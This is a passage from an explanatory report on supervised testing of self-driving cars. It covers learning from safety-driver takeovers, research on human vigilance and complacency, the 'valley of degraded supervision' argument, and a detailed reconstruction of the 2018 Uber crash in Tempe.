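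The test used 587 simulated scenes, reconstructed from takeovers that were kept out of the training data. The original software got through 416 of them (70.87%) without a collision or another fault. Training directly on the recorded driving raised this to 442 (75.30%), and training on the corrected targets raised it to 479 (81.60%).

Direct copying slightly reduced the success rate when another vehicle cut in, from 86.94% to 84.90%. The difference is only about five scenes, but it is consistent with the concern that copying late corrections teaches the car to react late. When the researchers removed their limits on which targets to replace in the training data, the success rate also fell, by about two percentage points. Even the best version failed in more than 100 scenes, and all of these figures come from simulation.

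Zhong and colleagues worked entirely in a simulator, where the expert was a program with full information about the surrounding traffic. They checked the expert's plans from just before takeovers and found that about 30% would still have led to a collision. The expert tended to brake along its planned route even when there was no longer room to stop, so the researchers gave it the option of steering around the danger. They also timed some takeovers close to the last moment when the expert could prevent a crash, and limited the expert's field of view to match SimLingo's so that SimLingo wouldn't learn to brake for things it couldn't see.

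After this training, SimLingo's success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points on a standard set of routes and from 55% to 66% on a set designed to be unfamiliar. Its driving score on long routes doubled from 22 to 44. The improvement on unfamiliar routes is the most encouraging, because it suggests that the model did more than memorize its training scenes. But the experiment used a programmed expert, which can't get bored or nervous, so it avoids some of the problems of human takeovers.

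Other researchers have changed what the software learns from a correction. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains the model to copy the expert's interventions, then trains it to prefer the expert's behaviour in those situations, and repeats both stages several times. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports field tests with nine cycles of driving and retraining, in which an expert stepped in when necessary. When a moving obstacle cut in, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but the software gradually learned to go around behind it. So software can improve on the expert's correction, although this example comes from a single scenario.

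### What a takeover leaves unknown

Some takeovers are needless. In September 2025, researchers in Munich drove a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software for 236 km, with a safety driver on board. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, sorted the 30 resulting disengagements into five groups:

- critical failures, where an accident was very likely without the takeover;
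- precautionary takeovers, where the software was misbehaving but would probably have recovered;
- takeovers to prevent a breach of traffic law;
- deadlocks, where the car had stopped safely but could not work out how to continue;
- false positives, where the software was driving safely and legally.

Six of the 30 were false positives. Five happened as the van approached an object it had already detected, and one happened at a stop line. If engineers trained the software to avoid what it was doing at those moments, they would teach it to avoid good driving.

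*DRARL* (2025) describes an automatic filter for this problem, which discards a takeover if no nearby road user's movements could explain it. The filter should remove many needless takeovers, but it could also remove some of the most useful cases. If an operator braked for a child the sensors had missed, the child would not appear in the recording, and the filter could discard the case. The Munich reviewer also had only recorded data to work from. Seegert and colleagues suggest that drivers add short notes at the time.

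The timing of a takeover is also hard to interpret. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 driver assistance. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, but a log can record the start of a human correction as automated driving during that time.

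The danger often grew after the person took control. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) for 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on that vehicle when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The drivers didn't necessarily respond badly, since braking takes time to work. But software that copied the whole sequence would learn to approach too fast and then brake hard.

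People also differ in when they step in. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Wang and Zhou, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. Test operators don't wait for a request, so the timing depends even more on personal judgement. A cautious operator might take control three seconds before a possible collision, while a more relaxed one waits for the software to brake. The same driving then enters the training data as a failure in the first case and a success in the second.

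Finally, a takeover stops anyone from seeing what the software would have done next. Zhong and colleagues had this problem even in their simulator, because early takeovers prevented some of the failures they wanted to study. They solved it with two separate runs. In one, the expert stepped in before the crash. In the other, which nobody can do on a public road, the expert waited until the software had hit something or broken a rule.

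### Estimating what would have happened

Developers use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In the method Schwall and colleagues describe, engineers place a simulated car at the position and speed of the real one when the operator took over. They feed it the recorded sensor data, run the same version of the driving software for a few more seconds, and check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with another road user's.

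An overlap doesn't prove that a crash would have happened. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator sees that she isn't going to cross and speeds up again. In the recording, the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows while the recorded car behind keeps going, the two will appear to collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded behaviour with a model of how a person would respond.

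Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with an operator in the driver's seat. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones on the road. Many of the disengagements without simulated contact may still contain useful lessons about hesitation, comfort or traffic law.

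The estimate depends on how the simulation models other people. For its published figures, Waymo used a single response for each situation, although real drivers vary in attention and reaction time, and a small difference in either can determine whether two cars collide. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the lane late at night. Waymo assumed that its driver was impaired or very tired and would not have swerved, which is plausible, but nobody can check it. Schwall and colleagues themselves call such simulations informative but not definitive.

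The car's recorded signals can also contain errors. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 97 in which the vehicle ahead was visible on video but appeared late, inaccurately or not at all in the recorded signals. A simulation built only from those signals could omit or misrepresent the vehicle the driver was braking for. Raw sensor data avoids this problem, but it shows the street only from the real car's path, so engineers have to reconstruct more of the scene the further the simulated car moves from that path.

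The same weakness affects tests of new software. In the simulations by Ren and colleagues, the car could change its path but the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements. Such a test can count a crash that another driver would have avoided, or miss the trouble a sudden stop would cause if other drivers reacted badly. Waymo regards simple replay as insufficient for this reason and uses simulated traffic that responds to the car. This is more realistic if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, which engineers also have to test.

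### The shortage of useful takeovers

If operators produce one informative takeover every 10,000 miles, collecting 1,000 of them takes 10 million supervised miles. At 100 miles a shift, that is 100,000 shifts, or about 400 years of full-time work for one operator. If the software improves and these takeovers become a tenth as frequent, collecting the next 1,000 will take 100 million miles.

How often driving produces an informative example depends heavily on what counts as informative. Waymo's 29 simulated contacts in Phoenix amount to about one every 210,000 miles, so collecting 1,000 would have taken about 210 million miles. A thousand takeovers would also cover many different problems. In the Chinese data, navigation, lane changes and obstacle avoidance made up 91.6% of takeovers, so 1,000 takeovers would include only 84 examples of everything else, including braking and traffic lights.

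Customers' cars can provide far more miles. If 100,000 customers each drive 20 supervised miles a day, they cover 2 million miles a day and, at one informative takeover per 10,000 miles, produce 1,000 examples in five days. But customers don't write reports, and they switch the system off for many ordinary reasons. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers after removing planned turns, lane changes, stops at junctions and unclear cases. Customers are also worse placed than trained operators to supervise software that a company is still improving.

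Silent testing, often called shadow mode, avoids that risk. A person drives while the software plans what it would do, without controlling the car. Engineers then look for moments when the plan and the person's driving differ. Aurora compared its software with recordings of its own operators, for example to see whether the software would have started a right turn sooner. Aurora said in 2020 that miles driven by hand were sometimes more valuable than automated ones. A company that can run the software on customers' cars can make the comparison over many more miles, including miles driven without driver assistance.

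A disagreement between the software and the driver doesn't show which was right, since the person may have been driving badly or there may have been two good options. Silent testing also can't show how errors compound. If the software plans to steer slightly too far to the right, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the next plan starts from there. The software only encounters situations that a person has driven into, a limitation that DAgger was meant to remove.

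Synthetic scenarios can put the software into situations that would be too dangerous or too rare to collect. Waymo can generate artificial camera and lidar data from a description of a scene, and change the weather or the time of day. A single takeover can also yield many simulations, as Aurora's 50 show, but these are less useful than 50 separate takeovers because they all involve the same basic hazard. Software can also learn to rely on quirks of the simulator that don't exist on the road.

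Waymo also collects data from cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The company says it once relied heavily on manual driving but now has far more driverless miles than manual ones. It argues that neither simulation nor test drivers can replace this experience, partly because human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over unusual situations. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since few competitors have comparable mileage. But driverless recordings do have an advantage over recordings of takeovers, because they show how the software's own decision turned out. A company can only collect them safely once its software is good enough to drive without an operator.

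## Why supervision gets harder as the software improves

Until a company can remove the operator, its testing depends on a person watching for failures that should become rarer with each release. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, mostly with radar screens and flight simulators, and have repeatedly found that people get worse at it within half an hour. It is less clear how far these results apply to trained operators in test cars.

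### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more submarine blips they missed, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a simple substitute for the radar screen. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Volunteers had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps.

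The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance dropped by about 10% after 30 minutes and fell more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch, though Shalev calls the decline drastic. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Mackworth also told some volunteers that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference. Others did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone message while they watched, but they improved sharply when the message came and encouraged them to try harder. A company therefore can't rely on telling its operators beforehand how much depends on them, though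 well-timed encouragement may help.

People also detect a larger share of signals, and respond faster, when signals come often. Mackworth's volunteers had 36 skips an hour to detect at the rate Shalev gives, or 24 at the rate in Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. An operator who supervises good software may wait months or years for a single signal.

Rarity matters partly because it changes how much evidence people want before they respond. An observer can miss a signal because it is hard to perceive or because it doesn't seem convincing enough to report. The National Academies review found that detection often declined because observers became more cautious about reporting, perhaps having learned how rare the signals were.

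A made-up example shows how reasonable that caution can seem in a car. Suppose the car brakes late on 90% of the approaches where its software has missed something, and on 1% of the approaches where the software is working properly. If the software fails on one approach in 100, about half the cases of late braking are real failures. If it fails on one approach in 10,000, only about one case in 112 is a real failure, and taking over in the other 111 would be needless. The late braking looks the same to the operator in both cars. The operator should still take over, since a needless takeover usually does little harm and a missed failure could kill someone, but it must be hard to keep doing so after a hundred false alarms.

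The decline doesn't always occur. Adams and colleagues asked people to monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. When Jerison gave people three displays to watch, their performance deteriorated from the first signal onward. The reviewers couldn't fully explain the difference. Fisk and Schneider found that the decline disappeared when people had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic. Experienced drivers probably respond to brake lights automatically, but few people have practised noticing when software isn't going to respond to them.

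A city street is also more interesting to watch than a clock face, so Mackworth's results may exaggerate how quickly an operator's attention fades in busy traffic. They may apply better to an empty motorway at night.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*. She pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then expect a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice than before, but has to step in when something unusual goes wrong and the job requires more skill. The most reliable systems may therefore need the best-trained people. Bainbridge argued this without running an experiment, so others had to measure the effect.

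### Testing complacency

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any faults. When the computer missed a fault, the participants had ten seconds to catch it. The researchers told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks but also to supervise the computer, which was not completely reliable.

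Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In every block, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) for one group of participants and nine (56.25%) for another. For a third group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

In the first ten minutes, people with constant and variable automation caught similar shares of the computer's misses. In every later block, those with variable automation did significantly better. They caught more than 80% after the fourth block, while the detection rate of those with constant automation stayed low. The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. Those who had used constant automation improved but never caught up with the other group.

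Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. Again, after about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

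This research only partly supports the idea that better automation makes people less attentive. In the 1992 experiment, people supervising the 87.5% computer did no worse than those supervising the 56.25% one. Attention suffered in both cases because the reliability never changed. Test software usually stays the same all day, so it resembles the constant-reliability condition. In a 1993 experiment, however, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

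Even the better computer left two failures every ten minutes. At 30 miles an hour, the operator of a test car that failed as often would have to take over every two and a half miles. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still matter at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they didn't test this.

The result for people with a single task is encouraging for an operator who only has to watch the road, and it supports giving the other jobs to a second crew member. However, Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task in his basic test, and they still got worse at it.

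Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Riley in which people could let a computer do part of a simple task. A third of the pilots kept using it throughout a period when it was failing. Gawron also reports Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents. Failure to monitor was the main problem among the errors of awareness, and its most common cause was distraction by another task. Pilots are a better comparison for test operators than students are, though incident reports can't show how often pilots monitor successfully.

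Some people seem more prone to complacency than others. Prinzel and colleagues studied 40 students and found that those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring an automated system. Across the group, complacency scores also correlated with proneness to boredom (0.596, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

The psychologist Eric Greenlee asked volunteers, rather than professional operators, to watch the road from a simulated automated car. They detected about 80% of hazards at the start of the drive but only 50% by the end, and their reactions slowed, according to Inside Science's *Caution* (2018).

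### The steps of a takeover

A takeover involves several steps, even though it may look like one movement of the foot. If a lorry has stopped ahead to unload and the test car isn't slowing down, the operator has to notice the lorry, understand that it is parked and that the car won't stop, and decide whether to brake or steer around it. The operator then has to act on the decision and stabilise the car, for example by straightening up in the next lane without hitting anyone.

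A driver can respond quickly to an alarm and still carry out the manoeuvre poorly. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 57 licensed drivers in a motorway simulator. An alarm sounded seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision scene, and the driver had to take control and change lanes. Across 466 takeovers, drivers who understood the situation better responded faster, but the quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far drivers' abilities exceeded the demands of the task. Each alarm came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, so the experiment didn't test people who had been watching for an hour.

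The kind of hazard can affect a takeover more than distraction does. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared simulator takeovers for a moving pedestrian with takeovers for a stationary crash scene. Drivers took longer over the manoeuvre for the pedestrian, and their responses varied more. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. A likely reason is that drivers have to guess what a pedestrian will do next.

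Operators keep their hands and feet near the controls so they can reach them faster. But *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies that suggest the time people take to get physically ready varies little between situations. Most of the variation in response time comes from working out what to do.

Stabilising the car takes time too. Wang and Zhou analysed American-led recordings of Level 2 cars. In braking cases, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. They estimated that when the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead, drivers typically needed about 2.1 seconds to resolve the conflict. About a quarter of these conflicts lasted more than five seconds. These drivers were ordinary users of driver assistance, and a trained operator might well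 do better.

### Alarms and silent failures

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm for the driver to take control. In their review, Liang and colleagues measure it to the driver's first deliberate input, typically a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a movement of the brake pedal by more than 10% of its range.

The review reports average takeover times from two studies. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 cases from the literature and found an overall average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and found an overall average of about 1.14 seconds, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Since the manufacturers supplied these records, most of the drivers were presumably trained testers. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 38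 metres in 2.72 seconds and 16 metres in 1.14 seconds.

Training and setting may each explain some of the difference. The testers were in real traffic, whereas many participants in experiments had been reading, watching videos or talking on the phone. Heavy traffic can also slow the response. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

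The average takeover time also doesn't show that some drivers need far longer, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Giving everyone more warning doesn't solve the problem, because drivers can mistake a very early alarm for a false one. Liang and colleagues conclude that longer warnings improve outcomes up to a point, then make them worse.

Silent failures, which trigger no alarm, are harder to handle because the operator has to notice them unaided. For example, the software doesn't sound an alarm for a pedestrian it has misidentified. Experiments that use alarms therefore don't test whether operators can notice a failure on their own, which may be the hardest step of the job.

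In the earlier example of a car approaching a red light, the operator had about 1.3 seconds to notice the problem and brake hard. Someone who needed the average 2.72 seconds would run the light, while someone who needed 1.14 seconds would barely stop in time, and only if they noticed the missing braking almost immediately. An attentive operator who has watched the light from a distance, with a foot over the brake, could react faster than both averages. An inattentive one might not respond at all, and average takeover times don't include people who never took over.

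Wang and Zhou's recordings are closer to this situation, since many Level 2 drivers take over without an alarm. The recordings also offer a clue to how people notice that something is wrong. Wang and Zhou calculated looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a looming value of 0.2 per second. They then compared the looming in each approach with the value predicted by a model of how people brake. For every 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the prediction, the estimated odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. So drivers seem to step in when the car closes a gap more aggressively than a person would, although this measure only slightly improved predictions of takeovers.

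The recordings still can't show how often people miss a silent failure, because every clip contains a takeover. The collection leaves out any approach where the driver should have stepped in but didn't.

The American research organisation MITRE (2021) concluded that human drivers can't reliably back up automated vehicles and that people make poor safety drivers. That is a fair reading of the evidence on attention, but whether a poor supervisor is good enough depends on how often the car needs help.

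### Multiplying two failure rates

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the two by treating the car and its supervisor as one system. Their central formula is

rate of unmitigated failures = software failure rate × share of failures the supervisor misses

An unmitigated failure is a software failure that the supervisor doesn't correct in time. "Misses" here includes noticing too late and responding wrongly. The formula doesn't cover dangers the supervisor creates, for instance by braking needlessly in front of a lorry.

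The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Software | Failure rate | Share missed | Unmitigated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | One per 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | One per 100,000 miles |
| Moderately mature | One per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | One per 50,000 miles |
| Very mature | One per million miles | 1 in 2 | One per 2 million miles |

Between the first two rows, the software becomes 100 times less likely to fail, but the supervisor becomes 200 times more likely to miss a failure, so unmitigated failures happen twice as often. By the last row, the supervisor misses half of all failures, but the software fails so rarely that the combined system is 20 times safer than in the first row.

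Koopman and Osyk use the term "valley of degraded supervision" for the dangerous middle range of reliability, where the car fails too rarely to hold anyone's attention. It resembles the "valley of danger" described earlier. Before the valley, the car fails often enough to keep the supervisor alert, and the main worries are tiredness and clumsy responses. Beyond it, failures are so rare, or the car announces them so reliably, that even a fairly disengaged supervisor may be enough. The argument excludes cars that try to leave the road every few seconds, because they shouldn't be on public roads.

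On this account, a company should tighten supervision as its software improves from immature to moderately mature, by checking more carefully that operators are alert and by keeping them in practice. A company can enter the valley without noticing, because takeovers fall both when the software improves and when operators miss more of its mistakes.

### Whether the valley must occur

Koopman and Osyk illustrate the valley with hypothetical curves. If supervisors stay attentive enough, the test car remains acceptably safe throughout. So they argue that companies have to guard against the valley, which is easier to defend than a claim that every test programme must pass through it.

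Let f be the number of software failures per mile and m the share that the supervisor misses. The supervisor therefore misses fm failures per mile. If engineers improve the software so that f falls by a factor of k, the combined system becomes more dangerous only if m rises by more than a factor of k.

A supervisor who starts by missing 1 in 1,000 software failures can get at most 1,000 times worse, by missing all of them. Once the software has improved 1,000-fold, the combined system must be at least as safe as it was at the start. If the supervisor misses 1 in 20 from the beginning, a 20-fold improvement is enough to guarantee this. A wide valley therefore requires supervisors who start out excellent and then deteriorate badly.

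None of the experiments described here has shown such a steep decline. In Greenlee's simulator, the share of missed hazards rose by a factor of 2.5 over a single drive, from about 20% to 50%. In the 1992 flight simulation, the better computer left two failures per block and the worse one left seven. People caught similar shares of both, so fewer failures went uncorrected with the better computer. But those failures came minutes apart, and the argument about the valley concerns failures that come weeks or months apart.

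The share of failures that operators miss can also rise for reasons other than boredom. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car has 10,000 failures per million miles. Of these, 9,900 are obvious, and the operator misses 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 100 are subtle, and the operator misses 1 in 5. That makes about 21 unmitigated failures per million miles, 20 of them subtle. Engineers then fix all the obvious failures. The operator now misses 20% of failures instead of 0.2%, despite being just as attentive, and the number of unmitigated failures falls slightly, from about 21 to 20. So a rising miss rate doesn't prove that a company has entered the valley, and a huge fall in takeovers may barely improve safety.

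An operator's early experience may also matter. In several experiments in the National Academies review, people who first trained with frequent signals went on to do better than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals came later. An operator who learned the job on software that often made mistakes may stay suspicious longer than a new recruit whose first car rarely makes them.

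Frequent failures don't guarantee attention either. The operator in Tempe was distracted even though Uber's cars reportedly needed help about every 13 miles. If that figure is right, her car was much closer to the table's immature row than to its middle one.

The number of miles matters too. A company with better software will usually drive more, so the total danger to the public could rise even as each mile becomes safer. A fleet that drives a million miles with one unmitigated failure per 100,000 miles has ten such failures. A fleet that drives 100 million miles with one per 2 million miles has 50.

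### The missing measurement

Using the formula requires a miss rate for trained operators supervising a particular version of the software on real roads, and laboratory figures are no substitute. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people reported only 25% to 50% of the small deviations in tasks that the computer was doing for them. If operators missed 1 in 5 failures of a car that failed every 100 miles, they would miss one every 500 miles. Test programmes could hardly continue at that rate unless most of the missed failures were harmless, so professional operators probably do much better than the people in these experiments, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

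To measure the rate directly from ten misses, a company would need to drive about a million miles with the immature software in the table, half a million with the moderately mature software and 20 million with the very mature software. The moderately mature software needs the fewest miles because it still fails fairly often and supervisors miss many of the failures. A large programme could therefore measure the miss rate in the part of the valley where it matters most, provided it could recognise the misses.

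Takeover counts include the failures operators caught and the takeovers that weren't needed, but not the failures operators missed. Those are difficult to count because many leave no trace in the log, as when the software mistakes a pedestrian for a post and she happens to wait. To find them, engineers would have to search the recordings for mistakes that nobody in the car noticed.

Waymo's early record around Phoenix comes closer than most to showing how often operators fail to prevent a contact. As described earlier, simulation suggested that operators had prevented 29 contacts with other road users, while 18 contacts actually happened. Those 18 may include some that no operator could have prevented, such as another driver running into the back of the car, so the share that operators missed could be lower than 18 out of 47, or 38%.

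Researchers could also insert failures into a simulated drive, and would then know exactly how many there were, but it is hard to make the failures rare enough. Researchers can learn little about how people supervise a car that fails twice a year from a simulated one that fails twice an hour, and they can't keep a volunteer in a simulator for six months. People who know they are in an experiment may also expect something to go wrong, which makes them more suspicious than an operator on a routine drive.

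### The comparison with learner drivers

Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* defends supervised testing by comparing it with learning to drive. Society lets learners drive on public roads, and then drive alone after a test he considers ridiculously simple, although teenagers remain reckless for several years. It accepts this because there is no other way to produce mature drivers. He argues that test cars impose a similar risk, but that the whole fleet benefits from the testing.

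He compares the car and its supervisor together with an ordinary driver. He roughly estimates that people have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, an injury crash once every 2 million, and a fatal crash once every 80 million.

The standard limits the share of failures an operator can miss. Suppose every missed failure led to a police-reported crash. To match an ordinary driver, the operator of a car that needs help every 13 miles could miss only about one failure in 38,000, while the operator of a car that needs help every 80,000 miles could miss about one in six. If only one missed failure in 100 led to such a crash, the operator of the worse car could miss about one in 385, and the better car would meet the standard even if its operator missed every failure.

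These calculations cast doubt on Templeton's claim that no system is too poor to test with safety drivers. He points out that people supervise cruise control well because they have to adjust it every few miles. But cruise control only manages speed, and drivers quickly learn to predict what it will do. A car that steers itself through a city can fail in many more ways. Frequent failures may keep the operator awake, but the operator has to be extremely reliable at catching them.

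Templeton also expects the car's and the operator's mistakes to be roughly independent, or even to offset each other, because a complicated junction makes the operator more careful just when the software is more likely to fail. This is plausible for junctions, but less so when low sun dazzles both the operator and the cameras, or when the software fails on a quiet road where the operator has relaxed. In those cases, the operator's average miss rate would underestimate the danger.

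The comparison with learner drivers works best for immature software. A learner makes frequent, familiar mistakes, so the instructor has good reason to stay alert and a fair idea of what to expect. Koopman and Osyk also worry less about operators' attention at that stage. Later, a test programme may spend years running software that rarely fails, a situation driving instructors don't face. The closest equivalent is a new driver who has just passed the test, but that driver no longer has an instructor.

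Society also accepts those drivers, which helps Templeton's case. A moderately mature test car with a half-attentive operator may well be safer than a 17-year-old driving alone. To show this, a company would need to measure how often its operators miss the current software's mistakes, because a figure from last year's worse software could make them look more alert than they are now.

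## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and the vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in it. Herzberg's was the first death in a crash with a self-driving test car, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

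The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software responded and where Vasquez was looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but doesn't assign blame, used these recordings to reconstruct the crash in steps of less than a second.

Vasquez was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting and a 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg started crossing from the wide median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. There were signs against crossing there, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a path to the road. Herzberg's blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest that her judgement was impaired.

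### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, still stationary | Still looking down |
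| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle and assumes it is stationary | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
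| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because Vasquez has taken control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from about 44 mph, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

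### How the software lost her path

The radar detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 107 metres away from her, five times the distance it needed for an emergency stop.

The software predicted an object's path using its tracking history, meaning where it had already been, and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the tracking history and started again.

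This made the classification errors much more harmful. Green estimates in *Death By Uber Part 2* that Herzberg was walking at about 1.9 metres per second. At that speed, she moved nearly 11 metres sideways between the first detection and the impact. The software didn't need to classify her correctly to detect this movement. Even a crude rule that objects keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction would have predicted that she would cross the car's lane.

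Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even a correct classification might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road away from crosswalks. In effect, the company had left operators to deal with a common hazard.

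### One second without braking

In an emergency, Uber's software held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". It defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

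If the danger remained after that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for hazards that didn't exist, a reasonable concern because a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's automated test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though not necessarily because of sudden braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might make technical sense. It objected to combining the delay with a system that would not brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable, because this left everything to the operator.

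Besides the delay, the car's braking limits were an obstacle. Its deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum allowed deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking immediately within both limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the first limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

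### Where Vasquez was looking

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

The operator could respond when the car alerted her. About halfway through the trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the software gave no alert about Herzberg until a fifth of a second before impact.

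Vasquez's personal phone account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The show was *The Voice*, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which it believed she had placed at the bottom of the console.

She has disputed that. She first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction near the time of the crash. She also told them that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. Her lawyers later said that the personal phone had been on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a messaging program on the work phone, near her right knee. In their account, she was only listening to the show, through an earpiece that Uber allowed, as Phoenix New Times reports in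 *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*

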